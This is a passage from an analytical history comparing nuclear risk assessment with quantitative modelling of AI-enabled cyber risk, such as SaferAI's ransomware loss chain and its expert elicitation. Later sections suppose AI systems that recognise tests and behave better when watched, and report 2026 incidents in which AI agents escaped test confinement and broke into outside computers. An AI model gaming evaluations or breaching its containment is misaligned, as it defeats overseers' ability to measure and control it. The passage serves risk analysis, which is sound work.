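Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to supply part of the missing conversion. In their pilot study for SaferAI, a research organisation, experts estimated the chance that a criminal group that had tricked its way into a large company's network would then succeed in creating and deploying malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25 per cent if the group had no help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

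The experts examined five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams took 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they had an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. The average estimate rose to between 30 and 35 per cent for the AI systems of the time, and to between 40 and 65 per cent for a system that could solve the whole set.

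These averages come from very few people. Nine experts attended, two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, whereas the NUREG-1150 panels had several weeks to prepare. They worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. For the fourth task, one group's final estimates were 55, 60 and 60 per cent, and the other's were both 33 per cent. The average of 48 per cent is not close to anyone's estimate.

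The higher group thought that many criminals had limited skills and would gain a great deal from a system that could solve hard technical problems. The lower group thought that the puzzles were too tidy to show much about real attacks. The members of each group had talked only with each other, and one member of the higher group raised their estimate from 40 to 55 per cent after the discussion. That expert may have learned something or followed the others. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles would not settle the disagreement and recommended uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a realistic task with AI than without it.

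### One ransomware chain in numbers

SaferAI then modelled nine complete types of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give the full working for one of them, in which a group of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public website or other exposed software. The criminals copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the expected worldwide loss from such attacks is

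10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

| Link in the chain | Central estimate | Range given | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 | Size of one large gang, survey figures and several assumptions |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Guesses about working time, checked against known victims |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given for each step | Judgment of nine steps |
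| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | About $0.35 million to $1.9 million | Company surveys and records of ransom payments |

The estimate of the number of groups starts from LockBit, a business that rented out ransomware and had 193 affiliates (customers who carried out the attacks) at its peak. The researchers assumed that three such businesses had 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones had 50 each, which makes 700. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups and that 40 per cent of those attacked companies of this size. They then multiplied by 40 per cent, the share using both theft and encryption, and by 29 per cent, the share getting in through a software flaw, which came from a survey of victims. Published sources put the share using both theft and encryption anywhere from 30 to 96 per cent, partly because they counted different things, and the researchers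 chose the most directly usable figure.

The chance of success is almost entirely a judgment, because criminals do not publish their failures and so there is no record of how often such attempts succeed. The researchers took the steps from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They put the chance of getting in at 60 per cent, running malicious code at 50 per cent and gaining an administrator's powers at 70 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of all nine steps gave 6.4 per cent. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If the true probability of every step were a tenth higher than the estimate, the product would be 2.4 times as high.

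The loss per attack has the best data. In a survey of companies with 100 to 250 employees, recovery cost $638,000 on average. The ransom adds an average of $165,000 per attack, because about 30 per cent of victims pay and the researchers estimate the average payment at $550,000. But they calculated that estimate by multiplying the typical payment in one year by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in another.

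Because the working is public, readers can find weak points in it. One of the calculations behind the 200 attempts divides LockBit's victims by its affiliates to get about three successful attacks a year each. The model defines an affiliate as a whole group, but this calculation treats the figure as three or four successful attacks per person, or about 35 per group. At an assumed success rate of 10 per cent, that means 350 attempts a year per group. If the figure is already per group, the same success rate gives only about 35 attempts, and using 35 in the chain would reduce the total loss to $18 million.

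Other evidence favours the higher number. American prosecutors linked each of two LockBit affiliates to four to six successful attacks a year. The researchers also extended their ransom estimate to all 3,000 people they thought were in the ransomware trade and got about $600 million a year, compared with a recorded total of $813 million in 2024. With 35 attempts per group, the same calculation would give only about $105 million. This comparison is rough because it assumes everyone in the trade earns about the same, but Rasmussen's team had less evidence against which to check its estimate of the chance of a meltdown.

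### Adding AI to the chain

No crime data show how an AI system that can solve a given puzzle changes these numbers, so the researchers returned to expert elicitation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, cites NRC practice as the precedent. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware model, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, in two rounds of 50 estimates. The researchers weighted the experts equally and did not use Cooke's method, which scores experts on questions with known answers.

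For the other eight models, the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts. In the ransomware model, which had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely, but all five were the same AI system, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

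With the best AI systems of October 2025, the simulated experts' 90 per cent range for the yearly loss from this one type of attack ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of 200. With an AI system that could solve every test task, it ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion. A regulator who set a risk threshold of $100 million a year could pass or fail either system, depending on which end of the range they used. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this choice, in which a cautious regulator would use the upper end of a range and one who wanted to avoid unnecessary rules would use the lower end.

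For two of the nine types of attack, the model implied that AI reduced the expected loss. The researchers suggested that this was because the simulated experts thought current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean. Livermore's revised earthquake estimates had shown how strongly the width of a range affects the mean. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

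Other researchers have asked experts about the final harm rather than the steps leading to it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk might be over five years under two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. This design can cover harms that are hard to divide into steps, such as damage to democratic norms. But it relies on broad judgments about events the experts have little experience with, and the Lewis group had advised extra caution with those.

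### Versions, parts and operating time

A reactor may run on the same design for 40 years, long enough for its owner to correct the risk assessment as pumps and valves fail. AI systems change much faster. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the Cybench tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent in 2025. SaferAI allowed for this by linking its estimates to test scores instead of a particular system, so analysts can use a new system's score to look up its estimate. But this works only while the tests are hard enough to distinguish new systems from old ones. Attackers also change their methods. The criminal group Cl0p, once known for both stealing and encrypting data, now increasingly just steals it.

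There are no failure rates for the parts of an AI system, so the SaferAI models divide the attack into steps instead of dividing the AI into parts. This is reasonable when people use AI to commit a familiar crime. It helps much less if the danger is that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, because the steps then depend on decisions inside the system. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, while a standard PRA assumes that analysts can identify most types of failure in advance.

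Operating time is easier to count for AI than for reactors, but harder to interpret. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that a harm can be very unlikely in one interaction and likely over a year of use by many people. Suppose people use a system a billion times a day. After a month without any harm, the 3/N rule limits the chance of harm to 1 in 10 billion per use. Even a chance that low would allow about 36 harmful events a year.

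The rule also assumes that the uses are alike. A developer learns almost nothing from billions of requests for recipes and letters about what happens when one of a few dangerous people asks for help with a weapon. The relevant number is that of serious attempts at misuse, which may be small and which the developer may not know.

### Safeguards that attackers can study

Suppose a developer has three filters, and each misses 1 dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss only one dangerous request in a million. Filters trained on similar examples may miss the same requests, which would be an ordinary common-cause failure. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for requests that get through, reuse them and can share them with others. The chance that all three filters fail then depends on how hard people search, so a developer can't measure it by testing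 random requests.

SaferAI's models leave out AI safeguards. Murray and colleagues explain that determined attackers could get around the safeguards of even the most advanced systems, and suggest adding a probability of access when safeguards improve. The models also leave out most of the victims' new defences, on the assumption that attackers adopt AI faster. Both omissions tend to raise the estimated loss.

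Attackers can also change their route in response to defences. Floodwater may break through the weakest part of a dike, but it does not search for it. In the survey behind the ransomware model, 29 per cent of attacks on companies of about this size began with software flaws and 30 per cent with stolen passwords. Fixing all the flaws would reduce losses by 29 per cent only if those attackers gave up, and some would probably use stolen passwords instead.

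Victims also differ in how secure they are, so an attacker who succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose attackers succeed at each of two steps 90 per cent of the time at the half of companies with weak security, and 10 per cent of the time at the other half. The average for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent, but the true chance of passing both steps is 41 per cent. SaferAI tried to avoid this error by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one, which is the right question but hard for people to answer for nine steps in a row.

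### When a system can recognise a test

Plant owners test standby pumps and assume that a pump that starts in a test would also start in an emergency. This assumption sometimes fails, as it did with the severed pipe at Big Rock Point. Unlike pumps, some AI systems may also be able to tell a test from real use. Wisakanto and colleagues list the ability to reason about one's own situation among the features that make AI hard to assess, and they warn that some abilities may appear only in real use.

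If a system behaves better when it detects a test, a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose evaluators run 3,000 tests without seeing harmful behaviour. The 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of such behaviour. If the system recognised 90 per cent of the tests, only the other 300 show how it behaves elsewhere, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. Evaluators may not know which tests the system recognised, or whether it recognised all of them.

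### Natural limits and outside access

For the other hazards in this history, nature or geography often limited how wrong an estimate could be. Gravity determines an asteroid's path, a flood can destroy only what lies behind the dike, and cosmic rays had already produced collisions like those in the colliders. Cybercrime analysts have a weaker limit in total recorded losses, which SaferAI used to check its ransom figures. For an AI system more capable than any before it, there is no comparable natural experiment, and future losses could exceed any recorded so far.

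A regulator's access also affects how far outsiders can trust a risk estimate. The NRC can require information from plant owners and compare their estimates with its own. But before it endorsed common standards for PRA, the owners of two plants with the same blueprints got very different results. AI rules that let each developer choose its own method risk the same problem. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different audiences, and institutions that keep risk models up to date. Governments could give AI regulators this kind of access more easily than they could create any of the other conditions that reactors meet and AI does not.

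### The 2026 incidents as precursors

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published investigations of one of these cases in August. The break-ins fit the description of a precursor, because barriers meant to confine the agents to the test failed and the result was still far from a catastrophe.

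Turning such incidents into an accident rate is harder. The nuclear method requires a PRA model of the remaining safeguards and a count of operating time. For AI agents, there is no accepted model of the remaining steps, and analysts don't even agree on what the final accident would be. One analyst might put the chance of a break-in leading to disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, and without an event tree they couldn't tell which estimate is closer.

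The unit of exposure is also unclear. If the chance was 1 in 1,000 and developers ran 1,000 comparable tests that year, the estimated rate is 1 in a million per test, or 1 in 1,000 per year. Hundreds of agents took part in the incident that METR investigated, but their actions had a common cause, so an analyst should count them as one event in a statistical test, as with the three meltdowns at Fukushima. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so the incident is less informative about agents doing office work. If developers do not find or disclose every incident, any count is a minimum.

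The incidents are better evidence about which safeguards can fail together. The 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse reactor showed how operators might misread a stuck valve, and nobody needed an accident rate to learn from it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists incident reports, usage data, tests of ability and uplift studies among the evidence that risk models should use. An analyst who assumed that a test environment would contain its agents now has reason to add a branch to the tree for the case where it does not.

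### For and against publishing the numbers

Two arguments for applying these methods to AI do not require the numbers to be accurate. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which general descriptions of risk do not. Their pilot study supports this, since it traced a gap of more than 20 percentage points to one question, whether success at puzzles predicts success in real attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar case for recording assumptions, since an assessment may fail if a hidden assumption is false.

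SaferAI also recommends using its results to rank risks and choose priorities, but advises against basing decisions on the exact values. The NRC made nearly the same distinction for WASH-1400 in 1979. Even SaferAI's rankings need care, because human experts assessed AI's effect on only one of the nine attacks, ransomware, and their estimates sometimes differed from the simulated experts' by a factor of ten or more. Comparing the human result for ransomware with a simulated result for espionage could therefore reverse the true order. Comparisons among the simulated results are safer if the simulated experts were wrong by about the same factor each time, but nobody has shown that they were.

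Part of the case against using these methods for AI comes from the researchers themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues reject precise probabilities for new kinds of AI disaster because there are no historical data to derive them from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for advanced AI have been studied too little. Murray and colleagues concede that their experts probably could not judge extreme losses well by intuition, although a few extreme attacks may account for much of the expected harm. People can also easily repeat a figure such as $102 million without such warnings, as they did with the comparisons in the Executive Summary of WASH-1400.

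The method is weakest for attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium-processing plant. Without AI, the numbers of such groups and attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any estimate of how much AI helps still gives zero. Someone has to choose a starting number above zero with no record to base it on. In the 1950s, the AEC asked its experts to do that for reactors, and some refused to give a number.
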